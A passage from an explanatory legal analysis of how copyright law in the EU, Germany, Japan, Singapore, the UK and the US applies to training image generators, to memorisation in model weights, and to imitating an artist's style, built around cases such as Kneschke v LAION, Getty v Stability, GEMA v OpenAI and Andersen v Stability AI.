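Both articles require the miner to have lawful access to the work. Under the directive's preamble, lawful access covers anything freely available online, so the illustrator's open website qualifies. Pictures that others have reposted without permission are harder to classify.

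An opt-out under Article 4 must be express and "appropriate", which for works online means machine-readable. The preamble gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples. The second example is odd because terms and conditions are usually written for people, not machines. The usual tool is robots.txt, a small text file that lists the parts of a site automated visitors should leave alone.

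These tools don't work very well yet. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the free licences, complained in *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, that there was no agreed standard for opting out and that existing tools, including robots.txt, were not respected. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta helped pay for, defends the opt-out as a reasonable compromise between developers and creators, but it too says that the system needs standardised, machine-readable reservations to be effective.

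Suppose the company that copied the illustrator's 300 drawings did so in France, to build a commercial image generator. It can't use Article 3, so it must rely on Article 4. If her website had no machine-readable opt-out when the company downloaded the drawings, and the exception covers this kind of training, the copying was lawful and the company owes her nothing. She can add an opt-out now, but it will only affect copies made afterwards. It also won't cover drawings that fans and shops have posted on their own sites, because she doesn't control the robots.txt files there.

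### One photograph in Hamburg

In the most important European case on image datasets so far, Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer in Berlin, sought an injunction over a single photograph against LAION, the Hamburg non-profit that built the LAION-5B dataset. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translated press release from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, LAION took the photograph's web address from an existing American list in the second half of 2021. It downloaded a preview image from a stock agency's website and used software to check whether the caption matched the picture. The agency's website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

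The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024. According to REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, the court held that LAION could rely on the research exception. Owners can't opt out of that exception, so the agency's notice didn't affect the result. The judges still discussed the notice and leaned towards Kneschke. They thought it would be inconsistent to let developers build ever better text-reading software under the mining exception without requiring them to use it to read an opt-out.

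On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal and went further in LAION's favour, holding that both exceptions applied. It agreed that LAION had copied the photograph without a licence. But it reasoned that comparing a picture with its caption is automated analysis and that whether the two match is information, so the download counted as data mining under section 44b of the German Copyright Act, which implements Article 4. The court therefore didn't need to decide whether training a generator on the dataset afterwards would also be mining.

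The agency's notice failed because it was in ordinary language, and Kneschke hadn't shown that software could read such a notice in the second half of 2021. This is awkward for a photographer, who has to prove what web crawlers could read several years ago, when the people who built and ran them know far more about it. But the reasoning depends on the date of the download. The same notice might succeed for a download in 2026, because language models can now read terms and conditions without much trouble.

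The court also applied section 60d, the German version of Article 3. According to *KI und Urheberrecht*, a press release from the appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, creating the dataset was applied research and no private company had decisive influence over LAION. The photographer could object that companies had used the dataset to build commercial products, but this did not change the result because LAION gave the dataset to everybody.

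That part of the ruling worries copyright owners because it lets a non-profit collect material that a company would not have been allowed to collect. But LAION published only links, so a company that trains on the pictures still has to download them itself, and those downloads need their own exception. For a commercial developer, that exception is Article 4, which is subject to any opt-out in place when it downloads the pictures.

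The appeal court allowed a further appeal. The Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026, the date given in dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026), and will announce its decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The decision may not be a final ruling, because the highest national courts generally have to refer unsettled questions of EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The meaning of "machine-readable" could well be one of those questions.

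### The opinion in *Like Company v. Google*

The EU's Court of Justice already has one generative AI case, and an adviser has told it how he thinks the mining exception works. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, says that Google used articles from its websites to train the Gemini models and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Its example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user asked Gemini to summarise the article, and the answer described a 25-metre pool that the article did not mention (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

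Like Company relies on a separate right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, rather than on copyright. This affects how much the case can settle.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), delivered by the court's adviser on 3 November 2026, recommends that the judges refuse to answer the two questions about training because they are hypothetical. Szpunar found nothing to show that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he concluded that training a language model is not an "online use" of a press publication. He still answered the questions in case the judges disagree, but warned that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional.

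Szpunar's answers favour developers. Developers copy protected works before and during training, but the mining exception generally covers those copies. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, sets out two limits. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protection. They must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts opt-outs made through robots.txt and Google-Extended, a separate setting that lets a site refuse Google's AI uses. A reservation in a website's terms of use could also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

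This last point fits the Hamburg appeal ruling better than it first appears, because both tests depend on what software can read, and the Hamburg judges were considering software in 2021. For the illustrator, a line in robots.txt is the safer choice. Cornelißen also reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt signal against AI training, so the illustrator would not need to list every company's crawler.

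Szpunar himself noted that blocking some of Google's bots may change how a site appears in search results, because those bots collect pages both for search and for Google's chatbot. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, uses this to dispute Szpunar's view that publishers can bargain from a strong position. The objection concerns news sites, but an illustrator who finds most of her clients through search engines would face the same risk wherever one bot collects pages for both purposes.

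The opinion is less favourable to Google on outputs. Gemini answers questions about current events by fetching web pages and writing an answer from them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), this can infringe the reproduction right if the chatbot obtained an article unlawfully, for instance by evading a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. If the article's expression appears systematically in answers, the provider also infringes the publisher's right to make the article available to the public.

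Google would be responsible for such answers if they were inherent in its business model or if it had not taken credible and effective measures against them. Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly agree to this use when they leave articles open to everyone. But it seemed to him that the dolphin summary did not infringe.

His view of training applies to pictures as much as to articles, since he discusses protected works in general. His test for outputs is harder to apply to pictures. Someone who reads a close retelling of a news story may have no reason to open the original, but people don't usually look at a drawing to find out what happened.

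The opinion does not bind the judges, although they often follow such advice. They had begun deliberating in November 2026 and had not set a date for judgment. If they follow his advice not to answer the questions about training, illustrators will have to wait for another case to learn whether the Court of Justice agrees with him on them.

### Whether training counts as mining

Developers start from the directive's definition of data mining, which covers "any" automated technique for analysing data. Training a diffusion model is an automated search for patterns. The guest post *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that collecting and copying lawfully accessible data for training fits the definition, and that accidental memorisation of a work is incidental to that purpose. Developers can also point to later legislation. Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer group that opposes narrowing the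 exceptions for generative AI, cites an Italian law of September 2025 that applies them to AI models. The EU's AI Act also refers to Article 4 opt-outs in its duties for model developers.

Copyright owners and some scholars pay more attention to the definition's purpose. They argue that mining produces information about works, as when a researcher searches thousands of medical papers for a link between a drug and a side effect, while training an image generator produces a machine for making more pictures. In their view, training also depends on how artists draw and compose, which is the part of a work that copyright protects, whereas the medical researcher only wants the facts in the papers. They add that the Court of Justice normally interprets exceptions strictly. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test)* (2025) makes the narrower claim that the exceptions don't allow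 all unlicensed AI development.

The wording favours the developers because the definition specifies what a miner must do with the works but doesn't restrict how the miner uses the patterns afterwards. The purpose argument is stronger where a model stores a work instead of learning from it. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court refused to apply the exception to song lyrics that a model had memorised, as Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports.

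Even if training is mining, it must pass the three-step test, a general limit on exceptions that EU law takes from international treaties. An exception may apply only:

1. in certain special cases;
2. where it does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work;
3. where it does not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests.

A court can use the test to refuse permission that an exception would otherwise give, but not to excuse copying that no exception covers. This is one reason the test doesn't turn the European system into a fair use system.

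Critics of free training think it fails the last two steps. They point to lost licence fees and commissions, as American claimants do when they argue against fair use, and say that selling training licences is now a normal way to exploit a picture.

Szpunar concluded that training passes all three steps. According to Schrepel, he accepted that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. But he also said that copyright doesn't protect anyone against competition as such, which is close to the American Justice Department's answer to market dilution, and that individual licences would involve considerable transaction costs. Schrepel counted 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. He adds that this doesn't make them wrong, and several are standard, but better evidence about lost commissions or licence sales could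 therefore matter in a later case.

The opt-out also helps developers here. An owner who wants to sell training licences can reserve her works and then negotiate, so the exception leaves her some control over that market. But the opt-out gives an illustrator little bargaining power if developers ignore robots.txt or if most copies of her drawings are on other people's websites.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that courts should apply the three-step test to each case separately. That approach might help the illustrator more than its supporters intend. She would have the same trouble proving harm against the developer of a general model as she would under fair use. But a competitor who fine-tunes a model on those 300 drawings alone, to sell pictures to her clients, has a much weaker case than that developer, although Article 4 itself does not distinguish between the two.

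### Japan's enjoyment condition

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a work in any way, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is neither to "enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it nor to let someone else enjoy them. Looking at a drawing for pleasure counts as enjoyment, but using a program to extract statistics from it does not, and the article lists data analysis as an example of a permitted use. The exception covers companies as well as researchers, and copyright owners have no general right to opt out.

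The exception does not apply if the user has an enjoyment purpose alongside the analysis, or if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs interpreted these limits in 2024 guidance that does not bind courts. Training a general model normally has no enjoyment purpose. But training a model further to reproduce creative expression from the training works does have one, because the developer intends people to enjoy the result. Since the test is the developer's aim, a few outputs that happen to resemble a training picture don't prove an enjoyment purpose, although frequent ones would be evidence of it.

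For training aimed at one artist, the guidance depends on the difference between expression and style. Style is an idea, so wanting a model to produce pictures in someone's style is not in itself an enjoyment purpose. But an artist's works sometimes also share protected expression, as when many of an illustrator's drawings show the same fox with the same torn ear and raincoat. An admirer who fine-tunes a model on them to get more pictures of that fox falls outside Article 30-4. If the drawings share only thin brown ink and a taste for rainy streets, the admirer is probably within it. In practice, the two aims will often be hard to separate, since someone who trains a model on 300 drawings of the fox to get the style is likely to want the fox as well.

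The agency reads the limit on unreasonable prejudice more narrowly than its wording suggests. Its main example is a developer who copies, without paying, a database that the owner sells for data analysis. A stock photo library that sells captioned photographs as training data could rely on this example, but the illustrator, who sells drawings and a dress, could not. The agency does not think that competition from new pictures in the same style is enough. It also thinks that a developer may fall outside the exception by getting around a robots.txt block on AI crawlers if there are signs that the site's owner plans to sell the material as a dataset.

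### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore's exception, in section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021, is probably the most useful to a commercial developer. It covers "computational data analysis", which includes using a work as an example to improve how a computer program handles that type of data. The statute's illustration is training a program to recognise images. The wording seems broad enough to also cover training a program to generate them, although that is a different task.

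The exception has no opt-out or enjoyment condition, and it isn't limited to researchers. A contract can't exclude it. The developer must have lawful access to the work, which rules out evading a paywall, and it generally can't rely on copies it knows to be infringing. It may use the copies it makes only for analysis, and may share them only for joint research or to let someone verify the results. LAION's practice of publishing links without pictures would fit this rule, but selling the downloaded pictures to other developers would break it.

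The illustrator therefore has no effective way to refuse in Singapore while keeping her drawings open to the public. A paywall would help, but new clients would no longer see them. The exception would also seem to cover the copies a competitor makes to fine-tune a model on her work alone. Under Japanese law, what the competitor was trying to produce would at least be relevant.

British law is the strictest of these systems. The IPKat notes that the United Kingdom introduced its exception in 2014. The country left the EU without adopting Article 4, so that exception, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, still applies. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. The researcher must acknowledge the source unless this is impractical. Contract terms can't prevent the copying, but the researcher infringes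 copyright by giving the copy to someone else without permission or using it for another purpose.

A university laboratory in Leeds could copy the 300 drawings to study how diffusion models learn. A company there could not copy them to train a commercial generator, nor could a competitor copy them to fine-tune a model and sell pictures, even if the illustrator had not opted out. An admirer who fine-tunes a model at home for fun makes no money, but still isn't covered because making fox pictures isn't research.

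Few claimants have been able to use this advantage, because the exception matters only for copies made in Britain. Getty dropped its training claim against Stability for that reason. A developer that rents computers in Singapore can train a generator there under a much more permissive statute and then offer it to British users online.

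## Whether a trained model is itself a copy

A developer that trains an image generator in Singapore makes no training copies in Britain, but people in Britain may still download the finished weights. If the weights contain an illustrator's drawings, someone who downloads them in Leeds copies the drawings there, and the illustrator may have a claim under British law wherever the training took place. If the weights contain only general information about how pictures look, the illustrator has to base any claim on the copies made abroad during training.

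The question also affects companies that host a model's weights or run them in an app without having trained the model. Such a company may never have handled the drawings used in training. It copies or distributes those drawings only if the weights contain them or the outputs reproduce them. A defence that covers training may not protect the company, because permission to copy a drawing for analysis doesn't clearly extend to distributing it to the public inside a model.

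### How much of a picture the weights can hold

Developers usually point first to the size of the weights file, which is far too small to hold every training picture. Stable Diffusion's 3.44 gigabytes leave about one and a half bytes per picture, even counting only the 2.3 billion LAION pictures with English captions. A single letter of plain text takes one byte. The High Court of Justice accepted unchallenged expert evidence on this point in the Getty case.

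The evidence is right, but the figure is an average. LAION-5B's 220 terabytes of pictures average about 38 kilobytes each, so a 3.44-gigabyte file could hold roughly 90,000 of them if it held nothing else. The experts in the Getty case agreed that a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and a small part for individual pictures, and that Stable Diffusion can produce images "nearly identical" to training images. They thought a duplicated picture was most at risk of this if it also had features that few other pictures share.

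The best-known measurement comes from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, a January 2023 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all. Every image started from different random noise, so the 500 should normally have differed. Where at least ten were nearly identical, the team suspected memorisation and compared them with the training pictures. A strict numerical test found 94 near-exact copies, and checking by eye raised the total to 109. Most of the originals had appeared at least 100 times in the training data.

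Both sides can use these numbers. As ordinary files, 109 average pictures would take up about four megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the weights file, so the file is easily big enough to hold them. But the team had picked the pictures most likely to be memorised and still recovered only about one in 3,200, although a better method might have found more. Duplication wasn't always necessary for memorisation, because when the team tried 500 unusual pictures on Imagen, a Google model, they recovered three that had appeared only once in its training data. The same approach recovered nothing from Stable Diffusion, even with 10,000 unusual pictures.

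*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) helps explain when memorisation begins. Tony Bonnaire and colleagues trained diffusion models on differently sized sets of face photographs. The models began to produce good new faces after about the same amount of training, however many photographs they had. They began to reproduce the training photographs only later, and the delay grew in proportion to the number of photographs. A developer with a very large dataset can therefore stop training long before most pictures are at risk of being reproduced, while someone training on a few hundred has much less time to do so.

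Removing a memorised picture from a trained model is difficult. Some engineers tried deleting the few weights that seemed responsible for it, but Antoni Kowalczuk and colleagues reported in *Finding Dori* (2025) that small changes to the numerical form of the prompt could still make the model reproduce such pictures.

A general model is unlikely to have memorised most of the illustrator's 300 drawings. The most likely exception is the drawing on her dress, because shops and customers post photographs of it. A competitor might instead fine-tune a model on her work. People often save the result of fine-tuning as a small add-on file of some tens of megabytes. A 30-megabyte add-on trained on 300 drawings has 100 kilobytes for each one, more than twice the size of an average LAION picture. The competitor therefore can't argue that the file is too small to contain copies, though its size doesn't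 prove that it does.

### Getty's claim in England

Getty's remaining copyright claim over Stable Diffusion was for UK secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in an "infringing copy" made by someone else, if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article is an infringing copy if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement". Getty argued that the model's weights were an infringing copy because the developers had to copy its photographs to make them, which would have infringed its copyright if done in Britain. On this argument, the weights did not need to contain the photographs, and Getty did not argue that they did.

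Stability replied that an "article" must be a physical object. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed. People kept electronic copies on floppy disks and magnetic tape when Parliament passed the Act, but the Act refers to storage "in any medium". She saw no reason to exclude a copy held in the cloud, since authors would then lose protection whenever someone both stored and traded copies electronically.

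She accepted Stability's other argument, that an infringing copy must be a copy. Both sides relied on a 2004 case in which a memory chip held data from a Sony video game for a fraction of a second. The judge in that case decided the chip was an infringing copy only while it held the data. Smith reasoned that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a copy of a photograph, even briefly, so they could not be an infringing copy. She held that the copying during training was "of no relevance" to that question.

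The wording of the Act gives Getty a real argument, because it defines an infringing copy by how someone made it and doesn't separately require it to contain anything. Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI* (2026) argues that the judge probably made a mistake on this point. The law firm compares training to baking a cake, where "making" includes buying and mixing the ingredients as well as taking the cake out of the oven. On that view, making the weights includes copying the photographs, even though nobody can recover them from the weights.

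The comparison would cover too much else. Suppose a critic photocopies a whole art book without permission while writing a review. The photocopying may infringe copyright, but it would be odd to call the review an infringing copy of the book. Getty can answer that training changes the weights directly in response to each picture, so the weights are more closely connected to the pictures than the review is to the photocopies. Still, the usual purpose of the import rule is to stop people pressing pirated DVDs abroad and bringing them into Britain. Smith's reading achieves that, because a pirated DVD contains the film.

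### Song lyrics in Munich

A week after the Getty judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled that a trained model did contain copies. GEMA, the German music collecting society, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them almost word for word.

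The headnotes to the LG München I's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), explain that a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original work with what the model produces from a simple prompt, without finding the work in the model's weights. A memorised text counts as a reproduction under German law because the model fixes it physically and someone can make it perceptible indirectly. OpenAI's models held the lyrics in this case only as probability values spread across many parameters, but the law firm CMS reports that the judges considered this irrelevant.

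A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next fragment. Mondaq reports that for the memorised lyrics these probabilities were often close to 100%, which left little chance of any other wording. Treating this as a copy isn't so strange, since a JPEG also stores a photograph as compressed numbers, from which software calculates the pixels. Unlike a JPEG, however, a model may return the work only for certain prompts, and perhaps not every time.

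The guest post *Lost in (incidental) memorization* objects that the court inferred a copy from small fragments, such as a 25-word chorus, and that a model's ability to reproduce a work doesn't show that it stores the work in a relevant sense. It cites an estimate by John Morris and colleagues (2025) that language models store only about 3.6 bits per parameter. This helps OpenAI less than it seems to, because a billion parameters could still hold about 450 megabytes, enough for the words of a great many songs. The objection about fragments is stronger, because a model might predict a short, conventional line without having memorised it. It is less persuasive for a long passage that the model reproduces almost word for word.

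OpenAI also relied on the text and data mining exception. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court applied the exception to the copies OpenAI made while preparing its training data, but not to the training itself. In the court's view, memorising lyrics was not part of mining, because a developer can analyse them without keeping them in the finished model. Advocate General Szpunar's later view that the exception generally covers training is consistent with the Munich ruling only if a work that remains in the finished model is more than a training copy.

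The ruling isn't final. OpenAI's appeal was pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

### The artists' claim in California

The artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* argue, as Getty did not, that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of their pictures, so anyone who distributes the model distributes the pictures too. The argument is especially important against DeviantArt, which ran Stable Diffusion in its own service but did not train it.

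Judge William Orrick did not accept this theory at first. In October 2023 he dismissed most of the original complaint and told the artists to explain what they meant by compressed copies. Their amended complaint cited research showing that models can reproduce training images. It also quoted Stability's chief executive at the time, who had claimed the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them.

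In August 2024 Orrick let the claim proceed. He reasoned that storing a picture as a mathematical representation did not defeat the claim at that stage, and that later evidence would show whether reproduction was a glitch, as Stability said, or part of the design. He had to take the complaint's facts as true, so he made no finding about what the weights contain. The chief executive's boast that the file can recreate any training picture helps the complaint, but the expert evidence in the Getty case makes it very hard to believe.

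The American statute defines a copy in a way that helps the artists, as a material object in which a work is fixed "by any method" and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, with a machine if necessary. That could describe a computer disk holding a model that reliably returns a particular drawing. The U.S. Copyright Office took a similar view in its report on training, saying that whether a model's weights are a copy of a work depends on whether they retain substantial protected expression from it.

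The artists would have more trouble arguing that the model infringes merely because the developer derived it from their work. In November 2023, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed such a claim in the authors' case against Meta, calling it "nonsensical" to treat a language model as an adaptation of the books in its training data.

Even if the artists prove that the weights contain copies, they may still lose on fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup assumed that the models had memorised the plaintiffs' books but still held that training was fair use. Anthropic, however, could filter what reached its users. A company that lets anyone download a model containing a memorised drawing can't do that, so its fair use argument is weaker.

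### Whether the rulings conflict

The London and Munich rulings differ mostly because of what the claimants tried to prove. GEMA presented lyrics that the models had generated from simple prompts. Getty accepted that the weights did not reproduce its photographs, and the judge noted that there was no evidence the model had memorised any of them. Her test could still cover a model that had memorised a work. On her reading, an article is an infringing copy while it contains a copy, however briefly, and British law treats electronic storage in any medium as copying.

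The English judge described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". A developer could quote this in a later case to argue that a pattern is never a stored copy, however faithfully it reproduces a picture. The Munich court rejected essentially that argument, so a British judge who accepted it would disagree with that court on the law. The English judgment is better read as leaving the point open, because nobody had shown the judge a memorised photograph.

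In a February 2023 email that came out in the Getty litigation, a Stability employee wrote that none of the models then in staging and development could be released, in part because they were replicating logos and copyrighted artworks. A claimant in another case may have the evidence that Getty lacked, if tests of such models reproduced the claimant's own work.

The near copy that the second user generated gives the illustrator some evidence that the model memorised her drawing, but she would need to know how the user got it. If a short, ordinary prompt repeatedly produces her drawing, the model has probably memorised it. If the user uploaded her drawing and asked for a variation, the likeness may have come from the upload, so it is weak evidence of what the weights contain. A near copy produced by a very long prompt describing every detail of the drawing would also be weak evidence, because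 the likeness may have come from the description.

She would have to do this separately for each drawing. A model that has memorised the fox on her dress may be a copy of that fox, but that doesn't make it a copy of her other 299 drawings. This limits what she can claim, but may limit her bargaining power less. If a court ordered a developer to stop distributing one memorised drawing and the developer couldn't reliably remove it, it might have to withdraw the whole model.

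### Training abroad and Getty's appeal

If Getty's reading of the 1988 Act is correct, British claimants won't need to prove memorisation. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal. The judge called the issue novel and important, and said reasonable lawyers might disagree about it. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026 and does not appear to have published a decision as of early December.

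Carpmaels & Ransford point out that the appeal judges won't decide whether Stable Diffusion memorised Getty's photographs, because Getty did not make that argument at trial. No British court has ruled on whether the training itself infringed copyright, either. The High Court formally dismissed that claim, but the judge insisted that the order record how Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could later say she had decided it.

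Getty's main policy argument, which its barrister put to the trial judge, Smith, is that a company should not be able to avoid British copyright by copying works abroad to train a model and then importing the model. Smith answered that Parliament can't have meant the rule to cover an import that isn't a copy. Her answer follows from her reading of the Act, so it does little to address Getty's concern.

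A win for Getty would have large effects, because the trial judge made findings of fact in case her reading was wrong. She found that downloading the weights in Britain amounted to importing them, and that there had been many such downloads, perhaps millions. She held Stability responsible for distributing several versions through Hugging Face. The parties' written summary of the remaining issues indicates that Stability would admit the necessary knowledge if Getty's reading were right. The illustrator could then use the same argument against a model trained in Singapore. She would have to show that the developer had copied her drawings, but would not need to find any trace of them in the weights.

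But the argument works only for models that people can download. Getty accepted that it did not apply to DreamStudio, whose British users never receive the weights. Developers could respond to a defeat by keeping their weights on foreign servers. The import rule would then burden companies that publish their models but not those that charge for access, which would be a strange result. For Stability, the outcome matters mostly for past conduct, because it has retired all the versions in the case, although copies that people downloaded earlier may still be on their computers.

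On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court went further against training abroad, ruling largely for GEMA in a case against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) describes it as the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can lead to liability for German copyright infringement. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* links the result to the model's reproduction of the songs in response to relatively simple prompts, which again served as evidence of memorisation.

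The court held that German law applied to the model because copies on servers in Germany contained the memorised songs. It applied American copyright law to the training in the United States and rejected fair use, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. It ordered Suno to stop copying the six works for training in the United States, stop storing them in the model, and stop offering that model in Germany. The order of the LG München I (2026) allows a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

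Other claimants can use the part of the ruling about the model more easily than the part about American training. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* notes that only collecting societies could bring the American claim in Munich, and only if the claim was linked to a German case. The illustrator could not bring it herself, but a society that manages visual artists' rights might be able to, if she had given it the relevant rights and it could show that the model reproduces her drawings. She could still sue in Germany over a memorised drawing in a model on a German server.

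## Imitating an artist's style

A model can learn to draw like the illustrator without memorising any of her drawings. Its weights then contain no copy of her work, and the first of the three users, who gets a new scene in her style, may not have copied any of it either. Many artists object to this imitation of style more than to anything else about image generators, but copyright gives them little help against it.

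### What counts as style

Style is the manner that recurs across an artist's works and lets people recognise a picture as hers without seeing the signature. The illustrator's style includes thin brown ink, pale colours and frequent rainy streets. Technique is how she makes the marks, for instance by drawing with a dip pen on damp paper. Composition is the arrangement of a particular picture, such as a fox in the lower left corner looking up at a lit window. A character is a figure who keeps the same identifying features from picture to picture, like her fox with the torn ear and the raincoat.

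Copyright can protect an original composition, and it can protect a distinctive character even in scenes the artist never drew. The American statute expressly excludes methods, which covers technique. It doesn't mention style, but courts generally treat a style as an idea, which the statute also excludes. A claimant also has to identify the work that the defendant copied, which is difficult when a style is spread across many works. The illustrator could show a judge all 300 drawings, and no single one would contain her whole style. If copyright did protect her style, nobody else could draw that way without permission until 70 years after her death.

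The boundary between style and expression is not firm, because both consist of the same choices. If an illustrator draws lines of the same thickness in 300 drawings, that thickness is part of her style, but it is also part of her expression in each drawing. IPKat's *ECS’s Opinion on Pelham II and its potential implications for AI-generated pastiches* (2025) notes the usual view that nobody needs a licence to copy a style, but questions whether style always counts as an idea rather than expression. According to IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026), Nicholas Emiliou, an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice, similarly thought in 2025 that someone who closely imitates the style of a single work may take elements that are original, especially in combination.

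The law professor Eleonora Rosati goes further in *The future of the movie industry in the wake of generative AI*, concluding that merely imitating a style may infringe copyright in the EU and the UK. Emiliou's view is easier to reconcile with the rest of copyright law because it still requires the claimant to start from one work.

### Where American courts have come close

*Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987) is the American decision that artists' lawyers usually cite in support of protecting style. In 1976 Saul Steinberg drew a cover for *The New Yorker* that showed the view west from Manhattan, with a few city blocks in detail, then the Hudson River, then the rest of the world shrunk to almost nothing. Eight years later Columbia advertised its film *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster that showed the view east from Manhattan towards Moscow. Columbia's art director admitted telling the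 poster's artist to use Steinberg's picture.

Judge Louis Stanton accepted that Steinberg did not own the idea of a New Yorker's self-centred map of the world, but still ruled that Columbia had infringed, without sending the question to a jury. He saw a striking stylistic relationship between the two pictures and called style "one ingredient of 'expression'".

The remark is less useful to other artists than it seems. Stanton also found that Columbia's artist had copied details of Steinberg's buildings, including ornaments and facades. Both pictures showed about four blocks in detail, with a narrow band of blue wash for the sky and a band of red along the horizon. The shared style added to the evidence that Columbia had taken a great deal from one picture. The decision gives little reason to think Steinberg would have won if Columbia had commissioned an unrelated scene in his whimsical style.

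Style claims also draw support from a test of substantial similarity that compares the "total concept and feel" of two works, because "feel" sounds a lot like style. The test comes from a 1970 case about greeting cards whose wording was too ordinary for copyright to protect by itself, but the defendant had copied the wording together with the drawings and the layout. A claimant can therefore rely on an original combination of unprotected elements. Courts in New York and California both use versions of the test.

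Judges don't find infringement when two works feel alike but lack similarities that copyright protects. Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026) describes a New York case in which a writer claimed that the *Crave* novels copied her unpublished manuscript. The court assumed that the defendants had access to the manuscript, so the only question was whether the works were substantially similar, and she lost. Judge Colleen McMahon later awarded the defendants legal fees. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge found that virtually all the similarities concerned unprotectable elements and that the claims were "objectively unreasonable from the outset". An artist who sues over style alone also risks having to pay the defendant's legal fees.

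The federal appeals court for California compares works using an "extrinsic" test, which looks at specific elements, and an "intrinsic" test, which relies on an ordinary person's overall impression. In *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, a photographer sued the tattoo artist Kat Von D, who had worked from his portrait of Miles Davis. The jury found for her, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026) reports that separate concurring opinions sharply questioned the intrinsic test and that a larger panel of judges might reconsider it. Dropping the test wouldn't necessarily hurt artists. A jury that goes by overall impression might accept a claim that is really about style, but it can also reject a claim about a particular picture, as it did in *Sedlik*.

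### The Hachette book covers

A suit over romance and thriller covers shows that the use of AI adds little to a claim about style. Robert Santora, a freelance artist, made covers for ten Sandra Brown novels published by Hachette. He sued after the company reissued books with new covers. Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026) dates the suit to 2023, but Weld (2025), in *Artist Accuses Hachette Of AI-Created Copyright Violations*, reported it as new on 20 June 2025.

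Press coverage treated the lawsuit against Hachette as an AI case, although the original complaint mentioned AI only once, alleging that Hachette had created or authorised the covers "by techniques such as artificial intelligence", using Santora's artwork. Hachette denied this and said its own human designers had made them.

The features he relied on were mostly general. According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, in *Romancing the AI*, he said the new covers borrowed a "look and feel" he had developed, including Brown's name in large sans-serif letters and a cleaner, more unified design. The firm expected him to have trouble, because copyright doesn't protect a large font or a sleek, modern look. But it thought he could succeed if his covers combined layout, composition, colours and lettering in an original way and Hachette had copied that combination.

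In July 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed the claims because Santora had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the new covers. The Law360 headline, *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*, indicates that the dismissal may not be final. To revive the claims, Santora would need to pair each new cover with one of his own and identify the protected choices that reappear in it.

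Proof that Hachette had used a generator would not have filled this gap. He hardly needed such proof to show access, since the publisher had commissioned the originals. It might have supported a separate claim about the upload, because a designer who uploads a cover to a generator copies it, but the new cover could still be lawful.

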